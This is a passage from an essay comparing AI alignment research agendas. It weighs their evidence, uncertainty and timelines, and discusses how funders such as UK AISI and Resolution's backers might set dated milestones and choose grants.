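| Working application | Absent | Supported | Absent | Absent |
| Improves with inputs that are getting cheaper | Unknown | Supported | Unknown | Supported |
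| Dominant approach failing for a reason that favours this agenda | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| New predictions confirmed | Absent | Unknown | Supported | Supported |
| Committed community whose work outsiders join or check | Supported | Supported | Supported | Unknown |

Provable safety has been applied to chips and compilers, and AI is making its proofs easier to produce. Few people dispute that the other agendas lack applications. Resolution, a new non-profit founded by supporters of singular learning theory and other alignment theorists, says that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build the most advanced models. ARC comes closest to having a learning curve, because Wu and colleagues measured how their method's error falls as it uses more computing power.

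The row about the dominant approach cannot help rank these agendas, because supporters of all four expect training and testing to stop being enough at some point. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they did, all four agendas would gain, and their ranking would change only if the cause of the breakdown favoured one of them.

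### How wide the uncertainty is

The likelihood ratios are uncertain enough to swamp most differences in the table. Suppose each sign could have a ratio anywhere between 0.7 and 1.5. Even this range may be too narrow, since the comparison with Cyc and other failures gave a ratio of about 1.7 for learning curves. For five signs, the product could then be as low as

$$0.7^5\approx 0.17\qquad\text{or as high as}\qquad 1.5^5\approx 7.6.$$

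An agenda that starts with a 5% chance of success could end up with a chance anywhere from 0.9% to 29%, and agendas with ranges this wide cannot be ranked.

These extremes require all five ratios to be at the same end of the range. If the ratios vary independently, their product will be between about 0.5 and 2.5 nine times in ten, which still puts the agenda's chances anywhere from 3% to 12%. Errors in the ratios alone could make the odds for two separately judged agendas differ by a factor of three.

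However, when two agendas have the same entry for a sign, the ratio for that sign cancels out when they are compared, whatever its value. It may therefore be possible to compare some agendas even though nobody can estimate their chances.

### Which comparisons survive

If two agendas start with the same odds and one does at least as well as the other in every row, it ranks at least as high no matter how the signs are weighted. Provable safety and singular learning theory each do at least as well as agent foundations in every row, but no other pair of agendas fits this pattern.

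Provable safety and singular learning theory, for example, swap ranks under two reasonable sets of weights. Suppose a working application has a ratio of 1.5, the lack of one 0.8, cheaper inputs 1.2, and confirmed predictions 1.5. Unknown entries count as 1, and the ratio for community cancels out because it is the same for both agendas. Provable safety then scores 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8, and singular learning theory scores 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. Now suppose applications are weak evidence about future AI systems, so that their ratios are 1.1 and 0.95, and reduce the ratio for cheaper inputs to 1.1. Provable safety drops to about 1.2, and singular learning theory rises to about 1.4.

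The ranking also depends on what counts as support. If only evidence from trained neural networks counts, provable safety is no longer supported by its compilers or by proofs becoming easier to produce, and ARC is no longer supported by its results on random networks. Singular learning theory then does at least as well as every other agenda in every row. But it leads only because of its confirmed predictions, and someone who gives more weight to the correlation of 0.16 than to the one of 0.64 could mark those "unknown".

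Agent foundations does not overtake provable safety or singular learning theory under any of these changes, but the gap may be very small. Its supporters can argue that a theory of future systems would have few confirmed predictions today even if it were right. If so, the lack of confirmed predictions has a ratio close to 1.

The condition about equal starting odds is also doubtful, because the agendas have different goals. Resolution says that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. An agenda with a narrower goal is more likely to succeed, but its success is worth less.

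### Three different rankings

The "best" agenda may mean the one most likely to succeed, the one that would be most valuable if it succeeded, or the one whose next year of work would teach us most. These can be different agendas, as an invented example shows. In it, each agenda costs 1 unit for the first year and 4 more to finish.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 4% | 10% |
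| Value if it succeeds | 15 | 180 | 40 |
| What the first year reveals | Little | Little | Whether it will work |
| Expected gain if the funder commits to all 5 units | 1.0 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Expected gain if the funder can stop after a year | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

A is the most likely to succeed, and B would be the most valuable. C is the worst choice for a funder who must commit to the whole programme, because its expected return of 4 is less than its cost of 5. But a funder who can stop after a year pays the remaining 4 units only in the one case in ten where C works. This lowers the expected cost to 1.4 and makes C the best choice.

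ARC's director gives all three kinds of estimate for ARC's agenda. He puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks there is a significant chance that, if the agenda fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He is recruiting for ARC, so a funder should not take the 10% at face value. The claim about learning quickly is easier to check, and it may be the best reason to fund the work now.

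He divides the agenda into two hypotheses. He thinks it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. A year's work will teach us more if it tests the second hypothesis, and results on random networks hardly test it.

### How a deadline changes the order

Neural networks had to wait more than 20 years for faster computers, but they were still useful when they succeeded. An alignment agenda fails if it produces a sound method after someone has already built the system it was meant for.

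Suppose one agenda has a 15% chance of being sound and would take 20 years on average to finish if it is. Another has a 6% chance of being sound but would take only 5 years on average. If a sound agenda is equally likely to finish in any given year, the chance of having a result within $t$ years is

$$p\left(1-e^{-t/m}\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance that it is sound and $m$ is the average time it needs.

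| Time available | Slow agenda | Fast agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 6 years | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 24 years | 10.5% | 6.0% |

Two funders who agree about everything except when advanced AI will arrive can rank the same agendas in opposite orders. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and discusses what theorists could achieve in two or three. In autumn 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years until human-level AI, or about 2032. That leaves roughly six years. Someone who expects human-level AI only around 2050 would have 24 years and should prefer the slow agenda.

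Agent foundations would lose the most value if superintelligence came soon. Gillen announces in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and two others have joined Resolution, so the work has an institutional home again. He also writes that their research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority.

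ARC's director argues for doing long-range work anyway. If present methods break down, he expects developers to gain months or years of delay at most. He expects people to spend much of that time on emergencies, which will leave them badly placed to start an ambitious project from nothing. This is a fair argument for preparing a method in advance, but it favours agendas that could have something usable by then.

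AI may also shorten the work. Resolution is investing heavily in automation for this reason, although it is not confident that automation will come in time. Gillen does not know how much automation will help his team. Faster proofs would move every agenda that depends on proofs up the table above, but finding good definitions may remain slow.

### Dated milestones

A funder who cannot rank agendas by their chances of success can still decide what each must show to get more money. Setting these milestones requires a sceptic as well as a supporter, because supporters alone tend to choose ones they expect to reach anyway.

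1. The supporter and the sceptic agree on a result, a date, a budget and an independent person to run the test.
2. Each writes down how likely the result is if the agenda is sound and if it is a dead end. If these two chances are nearly equal, they choose a different test.
3. The funder pays for the work up to that date, plus enough time for staff to find other jobs if support ends.
4. Before work begins, the funder publishes which results would increase, reduce or end the grant.

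Singular learning theorists already have some of the material for this. In its first progress report, Timaeus, the group that brought the theory into alignment in 2023, said its main uncertainties were whether researchers could estimate the theory's central quantities in large enough models and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic ones. Researchers have since estimated these quantities in models with several billion weights, though Ji and colleagues found that the standard method moves the weights so far that the model's predictions change. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether the local learning coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. A dated milestone might require supporters to forecast such a change in a new model before it happens. A less demanding one would be to raise the correlation of 0.16 on natural text to 0.5 in two new models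 by the end of 2027.

The ARC researcher says that good examples of heuristic explanations on simple models would be a huge win and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag", but he gives no date. A funder could ask ARC to beat sampling on one small trained network, chosen by outsiders, by the end of 2027, using structure it identified during training. ARC has already opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, so it could run this harder test in the same way. A test for agent foundations would need a published numerical prediction about an existing AI agent, and a test for provable safety would need a trial of a learned controller in the physical world.

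Ending support after one missed milestone would be too strict. Suppose a sound agenda has a 60% chance of reaching each milestone and a dead end has a 20% chance. If an agenda starts with a 5% probability of being sound, one success would raise that to 14%, while one miss would lower it only to 2.6%. A rule that ends funding at the first miss would stop 78% of sound agendas before they had passed three milestones. Reducing the grant after one miss and ending it after two or three, with the number set at the start, would be better.

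### How funders choose in practice

The UK AI Security Institute, a large public funder, lists five criteria for its Alignment Project in *How to apply*: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and budget are likely to deliver. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with an expert called a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the final versions.

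The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about one in thirteen applicants but more than half of the shortlist. The published timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the shortlist. If these reviewers resemble those at the NIH, they were probably better at removing weak proposals than at ranking the 101 that remained.

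None of the five criteria covers how likely the wider agenda is to succeed or what result would count against it. The requirement for practical use also puts agent foundations at a disadvantage, though proposals could meet it by advancing safe AI in other ways. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears after receiving reports on milestones, so it can stop a project that is not doing the promised work. But a project can meet every milestone without testing whether its agenda is sound.

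Researchers cannot count on a second grant even if the first goes well. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. One of these projects may end because the money ran out, so an observer would need to rule that out before concluding that the idea failed.

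Private funders can move faster. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after Resolution's first conversation with the foundation. The grant is several times as large as the whole first round of the Alignment Project. Of the total, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The announcement mentions no research result that would change the amount.

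Resolution plans a portfolio of bets, any of which could fail, in the hope that at least one will succeed, rather than trying to pick a winner. Five independent bets with a 5% chance each have a 23% chance of producing at least one success. If all five instead depend on one condition that has a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of success if it is true, each bet still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls below 10%. Automation arriving in time could be such a condition, since Resolution relies on it throughout.

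Resolution also wants its researchers to work closely together, arguing that science progresses fastest when talented people talk often. But in Zollman's simulations, groups that shared everything sometimes abandoned the better method too soon. Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial autonomy, which should reduce this risk. It could also protect its portfolio by publishing separate milestones for each agenda and asking outside sceptics to judge them.
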